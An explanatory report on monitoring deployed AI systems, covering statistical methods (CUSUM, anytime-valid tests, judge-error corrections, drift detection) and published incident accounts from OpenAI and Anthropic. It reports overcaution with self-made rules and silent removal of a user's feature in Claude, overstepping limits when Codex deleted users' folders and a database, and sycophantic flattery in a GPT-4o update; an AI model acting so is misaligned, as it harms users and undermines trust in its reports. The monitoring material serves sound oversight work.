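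The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that the reader never overlooks the fault. Thirty thousand answers from 300 heavy users provide less evidence than 30,000 answers from different people, because a fault may depend on how somebody uses the system. If an AI judge reads the answers and catches only 80% of faults, the number of clean cases needed rises to 37,500. The count must also restart when the developer releases a new version.

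### Adding up small increases

A gradual decline is hard to see because no single week looks alarming. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up the small excesses:

S = max(0, previous S + x − (baseline + k))

Here x is this week's error rate and the baseline is the normal rate. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in S, and people often set it to half the increase they want to catch. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. Suppose a hospital checks 100 random cases a week, with a baseline of 5%, a k of 1 percentage point and an h of 4 percentage points.

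| Week | Error rate | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 + 5 − 6 = −1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 0 + 7 − 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 8% | 1 + 8 − 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 7% | 3 + 7 − 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 8% | 4 + 8 − 6 | 6 (alarm) |

With 100 cases a week and a true error rate of 5%, chance alone produces 8 or more errors in about one week in eight. A chart that judged each week separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would raise an alarm only if that week's error rate passed 11.5%. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends this simpler type of chart for isolated errors and a CUSUM for lasting changes.

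The choice of h is a trade-off between false alarms and delay. These averages follow from the binomial distribution for the same 100 cases a week.

| Threshold h | Time to a false alarm if the rate stays at 5% | Time to an alarm if the rate jumps to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 8 | about 170 weeks | 5 weeks |

The better threshold depends on whether two more weeks of extra errors would do more harm than an unnecessary investigation. Checking more cases eases the trade-off. With 400 cases a week and h = 4, false alarms would be decades apart, and the chart would signal a decline about as quickly.

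These figures assume that the hospital knows its baseline rate. Even with 1,000 cases, it can estimate a 5% rate only to within about 1.4 percentage points. If the normal rate were actually 6%, the chart with h = 4 would raise a false alarm about every 10 weeks instead of every 31. Similarly, *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), which applies a CUSUM to models in radio networks, reports that its charts raised false alarms more often than intended after a short calibration period.

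Results from medical studies are mixed. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM chart to follow a model's sensitivity, and found short delays and few false alarms. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, got worse results from a chart that followed gaps in error rates between groups of patients. In 48 runs on synthetic data, it caught 40 shifts, missed 8 and raised 27 false alarms. The failures depended much more on the simulated population than on the disease. A supplier's recommended threshold may therefore not suit a particular hospital, which can check by testing it on its own past data.

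A chart also cannot show a decline before the outcomes arrive. If the outcome is death within 90 days, a three-week delay on the chart becomes almost four months. Staff have to leave out patients whose 90 days are not over, or those patients will be counted as survivors too soon. Staff can save time by using an earlier event that tends to go with the later one. Dolin and colleagues give readmission within 30 days as an example of a stand-in for a 90-day outcome, but warn that such stand-ins can become less reliable over time.

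### Tests for people who keep looking

An ordinary statistical test is designed to be run once. If a hospital tests each week's new cases at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but it will eventually raise one.

Some newer tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often people check. Statisticians call them anytime-valid. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on one that works as follows:

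1. The deployer estimates the normal error rate before deployment and calculates an upper limit for it.
2. After each new batch of checked cases, it updates the average error rate since deployment and calculates a lower limit for that average.
3. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit from the first step by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The lower limit includes a wide enough margin to hold at every step simultaneously, so repeated checking does not invalidate it. The wider margin also delays the alarm, because crossing it takes more evidence.

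The average since deployment also responds slowly to change because it includes every past week. Suppose a system runs for 100 weeks with 5% errors, then jumps to 10%, and the tolerance is 2 points. The average won't pass 7% for another 67 weeks, so even a test with perfect information would raise no alarm for more than a year. A CUSUM with a baseline of 5% and k = 1 would gain about 4 points a week and raise an alarm almost immediately. A deployer that wants the stronger guarantee could restart the average every few months, but it would have to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the restarts.

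### Correcting the count of an imperfect judge

An AI judge's count of faulty answers includes the judge's own mistakes. If the deployer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the count:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applied it to AI judges. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty answers, correctly passes 98% of good ones and flags 3% of all answers:

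(0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%

In 10,000 answers, the judge would flag 300, of which about 103 would be faulty and 197 good. It would miss about 26 other faulty answers.

For rare faults, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99%, the same 3% flag rate would imply a true rate of 2.5%, and if it were 97%, a true rate of zero. To measure a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point, experts have to label about 750 good answers.

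Many calibration sets are smaller than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and corrected its counts with this formula. Human labels for 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 87% (61/70) and a specificity of 97% (91/94). The study correctly carried the uncertainty in both figures through to its results. But a specificity based on 94 cases could plausibly be from 91% to 99%, and for a fault with a flagged rate of 3%, most of that range would give a negative corrected rate, which is impossible.

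The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all answers, which is doubtful when a developer measures a judge on one version of a model and reuses the figures for the next. Suppose the true fault rate rises from 2% to 3%, but the new version's mistakes are more persuasive, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. The judge would flag 3.56% of the old answers and 3.44% of the new ones. If the developer corrected both rates using the old sensitivity, it would get 2.0% and 1.8% and report an improvement, even though faults had become 50% more common.

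Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with real models. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. He summarised each judge by J, the denominator of the formula, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a useless one has 0. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using the same calibration figures for both models produced a confident estimate with the wrong sign for one of the biology comparisons. In mathematics, where the judges were better and more consistent, the estimates were relatively reliable.

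Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. This uses up much of the labelling time that sharing one measurement across models would have saved. When J is low, he recommends treating every estimate with more caution, because switching formulas will not compensate for a poor judge.

### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference takes a different route. Experts label a small random sample of the same traffic that the judge reads, and the deployer uses the sample to measure how far the judge's count is off. In its basic form:

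estimate = judge's rate in all traffic − (judge's rate in the sample − experts' rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of all answers. Experts label 1,000 of them and find 13 faults, or 1.3%, while the judge flags 32 of the same 1,000, or 3.2%. The judge overcounts by 1.9 points, so the estimated fault rate for all answers is 3.0 − 1.9 = 1.1%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. A bad judge makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

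A tuned version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 0, the deployer ignores the judge, and with λ = 1, it uses the basic version. The best λ for this example's judge is about 0.34, which gives 1.3 + 0.34 × (3.0 − 3.2), or about 1.2%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity correction when both use the same random sample. Their formulas give the following standard errors for this judge, assuming a true fault rate of 1.3%, 1,000 expert labels and a very large number of machine labels.

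| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 0.59 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.47 points |
| Experts' labels alone | 0.36 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.31 points |

For a fault this rare, two of the methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring the judge, because its false flags outnumber the real faults and add noise. Even the tuned version improves precision only as much as adding about a third more expert labels would. The gain is much larger for common faults. If 30% of answers were faulty and the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the tuned version would be as precise as using 2.5 times as many expert labels without the judge.

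The older correction still has one practical advantage, which is that the deployer can reuse the experts' measurements of the judge in later weeks without labelling a new sample, provided the judge performs the same in those weeks.

Zhang and colleagues combined prediction-powered inference with the anytime-valid test, giving it one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to an image classifier's input pictures. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined test raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version using only human labels did so at about step 800. A competing method with no human labels raised no alarm in that period.

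In a second experiment, a small language model began to receive questions it could not answer, and the average passed the limit at step 280. The combined test raised an alarm at about step 500, and the human-labels version at about step 530. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, the alarm came at step 450 on average. The delays are still long compared with the saving, and the researchers allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most of their experiments. A deployer that wanted a lower chance of a false alarm would have to wait longer.

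### When the system prevents what it predicts

A good alert from an alert tool may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event. The alert will then appear in the records as false.

In the example with 1,000 patients, the imagined hospital tool raises 200 alerts, 80 of which would be right if nobody acted on them. If treatment prevents half of those 80 deteriorations, the records will contain only 40 deteriorations among the 200 alerts. The apparent positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%, although the tool has not changed. The apparent sensitivity also falls, from 80% to 67%, because the 20 patients it missed now make up a third of the 60 recorded deteriorations.

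Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, published a correction in June:

corrected PPV = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)

P(D | A) is the recorded share of alerts followed by deterioration, and P(A) is the share of patients with an alert. CE(M) is the causal effect of the model, meaning the change it makes to the share of all patients who deteriorate. The tool prevents 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, so CE(M) is −0.04:

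0.20 − (−0.04 / 0.20) = 0.20 + 0.20 = 40%

Correcting the sensitivity in the same way returns it to 80%. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay well, needs no correction if the tool affects treatment only through its alerts.

The hospital cannot read CE(M) from its records, since nobody sees what would have happened without the tool. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the treatment:

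CE(M) = (effect of treatment × share treated after deployment) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

Suppose staff used to treat 40 patients in every 1,000 and now treat all 200 who have an alert, including those 40. If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points on average, CE(M) is (−0.25 × 0.20) − (−0.25 × 0.04) = −0.04. If the average effect differs between the 40 patients treated before and the 200 treated now, each half of the formula needs its own estimate.

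An error in the estimated treatment effect leads to an error in the calculated predictive value. If the hospital believed that treatment lowered the risk by 20 points instead of 25, it would calculate a predictive value of 36%. The error in the predictive value grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. It almost disappears when the tool cannot increase the number of treatments, for instance because intensive care is always full.

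The researchers ran two sets of simulations. In the first, they took a published deterioration model and altered the patients' records as if staff had acted on its alerts. The model's true AUROC, its chance of ranking a patient who would deteriorate above one who would not, was 0.86. As treatment became more frequent and effective, the apparent AUROC fell to 0.24, far worse than guessing, because treatment prevented deterioration that the model had correctly predicted. A hospital that believed this figure might have abandoned a useful tool.

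The second set tested the correction on 1,000,000 simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, who differed in how readily they used the alerts. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the uncorrected predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, including one in which a new blood test or similar innovation also changed who received treatment. They were least stable at high thresholds, where there were few alerts.

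The simulation result is good evidence that the algebra is right, but the researchers knew how the simulated data arose. A real hospital has to estimate the effect of treatment from patients whom doctors chose to treat, often because they looked worse. If the records leave out something the doctors noticed, the estimate will be wrong, and no test can prove that nothing is missing. The method also covers only tools that predict a yes-or-no outcome once per patient. Many deterioration scores are recalculated throughout a stay, so the method does not yet apply to them directly.

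The alternative is to withhold alerts from randomly selected patients and see how many of them deteriorate. This needs no estimate of the treatment effect, but in the example, one in five patients whose alerts were withheld would suffer a deterioration that treatment could have prevented. Withholding alerts from 10% of the 1,000 patients would suppress about 20 alerts, cause about 4 avoidable deteriorations and measure the predictive value only to within about 21 percentage points. To measure it to within 5 points, the hospital would have to withhold about 370 alerts, which would cause about 74 avoidable deteriorations.

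Ansari and colleagues see this as an ethical problem once the tool has become part of standard care. It is easier to justify at the start, when nobody knows whether the tool helps and the hospital may not be able to give it to every ward anyway. If the hospital chooses the first wards at random, the difference in deterioration rates between wards with and without the tool is an estimate of CE(M). After every ward has the tool, the hospital could use that estimate in the correction as long as the treatment and the way staff respond stay much the same.

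### Looking for drift without correct answers

Inputs arrive immediately, so a deployer such as a hospital can test them for drift long before it knows any outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common method, compares the distribution of a variable in two periods. For every value, it finds the share of patients at or below that value in each period. Its result, D, is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of patients used to be 60 or younger and now 48% are, D is at least 0.08. With 1,000 patients in each period, a D above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, so the hospital would conclude that the age distribution of its patients had changed.

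With 100,000 patients in each period, a gap of 0.006 would be statistically significant, although a change that small would hardly affect any model. A hospital that tests 20 independent variables at the 5% level also has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Feng and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to the inputs the model relies on most.

Images need an extra step because a single pixel means little. Luis and colleagues, who monitored two chest X-ray products in the UK, had a model turn each image into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to their main patterns of variation, and measured how far each X-ray lay from the centre of the usual ones. They also monitored the products' outputs with a CUSUM that allowed for each patient's age and sex. To look for a doubling of the odds of a positive finding, such a chart adds a score for each X-ray:

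- positive finding: ln[2 / (1 + p)]
- no finding: ln[1 / (1 + p)]

Here p is the expected chance of a finding for that patient. If p is 10%, a positive finding adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 50%, a positive finding adds 0.29, because it is less surprising. The researchers simulated 5,000 sequences for each finding to set a threshold with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. An alarm would show that the product was reporting a finding more often than patients' ages and sexes explained, but not whether the product had become less accurate or the patients sicker.

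Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself. If a model's risk scores are well calibrated, patients with a score of 40% deteriorate 40% of the time, so the average score among patients with an alert predicts what share of alerts will be right. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists related signals, such as a change in the model's confidence or in how often it predicts each outcome. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) bases its alarm on disagreement between predictive models. They tested the method on hospital records and standard datasets, and report few false alarms when a shift in the data was harmless.

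None of these methods can detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. If a new treatment halves the risk of patients who look just like last year's, the model's scores do not change, and neither does any other statistic calculated from the inputs. The estimated predictive value will stay at 40% while the real one falls to 20%, and only outcomes or expert verdicts can reveal the fall.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, warns that drift can also occur without harm. Drift can even hide harm. Suppose a tool makes errors on 2% of younger patients and 8% of older ones.

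| Situation | Share of younger patients | Errors, younger | Errors, older | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 2% | 8% | 5.0% |
| More younger patients arrive | 70% | 2% | 8% | 3.8% |
| Tool gets worse for older patients | 50% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% |
| Both changes happen | 70% | 2% | 12% | 5.0% |

In the second row, a drift test would raise an alarm even though the overall error rate had fallen. In the third, the ages haven't changed, so a test of the inputs might find nothing. In the last row, a chart of the overall error rate would stay flat while errors for older patients rose by 50%. A hospital could detect this only by checking error rates within each age group, which requires more cases with known correct answers.

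### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring of medical AI should use formal tests with stated error rates. They write that clinicians now mostly check average performance by hand and occasionally, so patients may suffer serious harm before anyone notices a decline. A formal test also lets a regulator see in advance what would count as a failure and repeat the analysis afterwards.

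They separate two questions that hospitals often merge. One set of tests checks for a change in the data. If it detects one, a second test checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance, τ, that the hospital chose on clinical grounds. If so, the hospital looks for the patients most affected and collects correct answers for them first. They also propose a test against a fixed minimum, for systems that must meet a specification, and a test for changes in which patients receive wrong predictions, which could detect the problem in the last row of the table.

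They argue persuasively for setting a tolerance in advance, but their performance test starts by assuming that the system is still good enough. Suppose a tool had 5% errors in 2,000 cases before deployment and has 7% in 500 cases since, with a tolerance of 1 point. The test would not find a significant decline, because with so few cases the observed error rate would have to reach about 8%. But the data also don't show that the decline is within the tolerance, since it could plausibly be as large as 4 points. A hospital that checked even fewer cases would be even less likely to find a decline, and might be wrongly reassured. For a dangerous system, it would be safer to require evidence that performance is still acceptable.

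Dolin and colleagues also consider rival approaches. A model that constantly updates itself could adapt to drift, but it needs a frequent supply of correct answers and makes it hard for an auditor to tell which version made a decision. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but depends on prior assumptions that hospitals can seldom justify. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers and widens it when the prediction is less certain, tends to react only after performance has dropped. Dolin and colleagues' own tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which an outbreak on one ward would violate.

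They leave language models and most questions of cause and effect to later work. Leaving out cause and effect matters for any tool that leads to treatment. In the 1,000-patient example, a formal test would compare 80 correct alerts out of 200 with 40 out of 200 and find that chance would produce so large a fall less than once in 100,000 times. The test would be statistically valid, but the hospital would still be wrong to conclude that the tool had declined. It must adjust the outcomes for the effect of treatment before running the test.

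## What have users and monitoring found in chat and coding assistants that tests missed?

Developers of chat and coding assistants seldom learn whether an answer was right, whereas a hospital eventually learns which of its patients deteriorated, so it can calculate error rates and check whether they change. Complaints are often a developer's first evidence of a fault. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of faults that their tests missed. Most of these faults came to light because users kept complaining, and some lasted a month or more.

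### A ChatGPT update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it was more likely to respond in ways that pleased users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

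The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and described no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

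Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Some expert testers on the staff said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not added a test for it to the release process. It released the update because it gave more weight to the good test results and user feedback than to a few experts' unease.

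The trial with users was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and by which of two answers people prefer. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, and the flattery will then improve the trial's results. A larger trial using the same measures would not have fixed this. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also admitted giving too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

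The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say whether staff or users alerted it to the problem.

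OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users opt in to an early trial and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

### Three server faults and one confusing set of complaints

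Some of Claude's answers got worse in August 2025 although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to the servers and software that run them:

- **Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the work across its servers sent many more requests there. The share peaked at 16% for one hour on 31 August.
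- **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- **Missing best choice.** Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks from the likeliest. In late August, engineers rewrote the code for this step and removed an old workaround that they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

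Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the misrouting began. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

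Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were noisy. Faults in small parts of the traffic also barely change the average. Suppose Claude normally fails 10% of test tasks, but fails 20% when a request goes to the wrong server. The table shows how many tasks Anthropic would need for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level, if it knew the normal failure rate exactly.

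| Requests in the test | Failure rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 10.08% | about 1.1 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 11.6% | about 2,900 |
| Only the wrong servers | 20% | about 85 |

Testing each group of servers separately would therefore have been far more effective than running a bigger overall test.

Privacy controls slowed the investigation because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The token-dropping bug was also hard to pin down, since the same prompt could work once and then fail, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routine server change.

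Anthropic's first public notice, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, reported a 56.5-hour decline in Claude Opus 4.1 and the same fault in Opus 4.0. Anthropic undid the faulty setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, though the routing fix reached some cloud services later. It also removed the token-dropping code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. It did not remove the code from Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the same bug. It has since added a check for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that handle real requests.

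### Six weeks of trouble in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium because some users had complained that long thinking made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good tradeoff. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the decision. The tests had detected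 a decline, and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts this among the problems that internal tests failed to catch.

The bug of 26 March was harder to spot. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, leaving the model with less and less of that record. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. They probably also reached their usage limits sooner, because the servers could no longer reuse their earlier processing of the conversation.

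The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal to the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When it later ran its automated reviewer on the code again, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. That is promising, but it was a single bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

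The last change was an instruction in the system prompt, added on 16 April to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

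According to InfoQ, a user named Stella Laurenzo had meanwhile audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one recent change hid the model's reasoning from the screen but did not reduce it. Users can document a change in behaviour with such an audit, but they may not be able to tell whether the model is reasoning less or its reasoning is hidden.

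Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence.

An outside benchmark would probably not have caught the faulty instruction in time. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. To be statistically significant, a change in the pass rate has to be about 13.8% on one day's results, or 2.3% over four weeks (1,400 tasks). The instruction lasted only four days. Thariq, another member of the Claude Code team, reported another short fault, which began on 26 January 2026 and ended with a rollback two days later.

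### Complaints without one clear cause

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after releasing a new Codex model in September 2025. Neither staff use nor the main product statistics showed a decline. Tibo (2025) describes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* how the team then assigned some of its best engineers to the problem full time. They improved the feedback command so that they could trace a report to the exact hardware involved, and triaged more than 100 issues a day.

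The engineers also tested each type of hardware and modelled how the share of users who kept using Codex varied with the servers, software version and other factors. Both analyses suggested that Codex performed slightly worse on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed. Of the cases described here, this is the closest to automatic measurement detecting a decline in quality on its own, although complaints had prompted the search. The team also found a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. It ruled out several other possible causes, such as recent changes to the prompt, and concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints.

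The investigation missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch describes a security measure, first released on 1 October 2025, that removed settings some programs use to find fast mathematical libraries. The programs still ran, but slowly, with one calculation taking 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. No error message appeared, and the fault affected only people with certain software set-ups. johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI accepted a fix the next day.

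In a dispute that began in November 2026 and is still open, some Claude users accuse the model of secretly undermining their work, especially machine-learning research, Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. One company founder wrote that Claude had agreed to build a racial filter for a dating service, then removed it without saying so. Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage work. It says some reports look like "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. It also says it limited some AI research skills when training its Fable 5.2 model.

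Anthropic's record makes the denial harder for outsiders to assess. In June 2026, it released Fable 5 with safeguards that quietly made the model less effective at certain tasks, then apologised after users objected. A user who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the cause is a deliberate limit, a fault or an ordinary mistake. Anthropic can compare its training records with the reported sessions but has not published such a comparison.

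### When tests gave a partial warning

OpenAI's tests did catch part of a problem with GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, warned that in coding tasks the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. A separate test measured whether the models avoided overwriting the user's data during a task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and level with it on a measure that also required finishing the task.

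Within days, users reported serious losses. The investor Matt Shumer said Codex had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes a developer who lost an entire production database. The OECD's incident record, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), is dated 12 July.

By 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, had explained the deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). They happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to their computer without the usual protections. The model would try to change HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It would then delete the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux described only "a handful of reports", so the rate may have been very low. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That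 Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by 20 August OpenAI had made Codex check the target of every deletion command. This check protects users even if the model repeats the mistake.

Analysing production traffic can reveal the cause of a problem that users notice. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked for the check to include two words, one of which was "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word had risen by 175%. OpenAI didn't find this alarming, but the habit grew with GPT-5.4. Staff then found that answers in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Those figures mean that mentions were about 78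 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

OpenAI followed the clue to a training score that favoured answers with creature words. It had applied that score only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit had spread to answers given without that personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the score from training. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to avoid mentioning the creatures. The fault was mostly harmless, but a more dangerous habit could spread in the same way.

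### How long each fault lasted

The companies report when a fault started and when it was repaired more consistently than when someone first noticed it, so the last column gives the time from start to repair.

| Fault | Tests before release | First to notice | Start to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | Good scores, some uneasy experts | Experts in part, then users or staff | 3 days to a partial fix, 5 to full rollback |
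| Claude: misrouted requests | No decline found | Users | 30 days |
| Claude: corrupted output | No decline found | Users | 8 days |
| Claude: missing best choice | No decline found | Unclear for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Slight decline, accepted | Users | 34 days |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | No fault found | Users | 15 days |
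| Claude Code: word limit | No decline found | Staff, through broader tests | 4 days |
| Codex: slow libraries | Not stated | Users | 100 days |
| GPT-5.6: deleted files | More overreach, similar overwriting | Users | Up to 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.1 onwards: goblins | No test | Users and staff | About 4 months, then recurred in GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI probably recognised the flattery quickly because everyone received the update within two days and the symptom was easy to describe. Faults that affected only a few people, or caused different symptoms for different people, usually took weeks to recognise. Anthropic recognised the problem with the word limit sooner because it was already investigating Claude Code when it made the change.

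Companies deal with complete failures much faster. On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail, and Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix six minutes after the first public notice. OpenAI (2026) describes on its status page an outage on 2 June that lasted about two and a quarter hours. Failed requests produce error codes that software can count, but the same logs record a forgetful or flattering answer as a success.

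### What the published cases can support

Many of these faults lay outside the model, in server routing, a default setting or the code that stores a conversation. A developer will miss them if it tests only the model, or if its staff use a different version from the one the public uses. OpenAI moved all its staff to the public set-up of Codex in October 2025, and Anthropic announced a similar but less complete change six months later. Other faults involved qualities that nobody had a test for, such as flattery, or conditions that the tests didn't cover, such as resuming a session after an hour. Checking results separately for each server type, software version and product feature should find more of the faults that affect only a small share of traffic.

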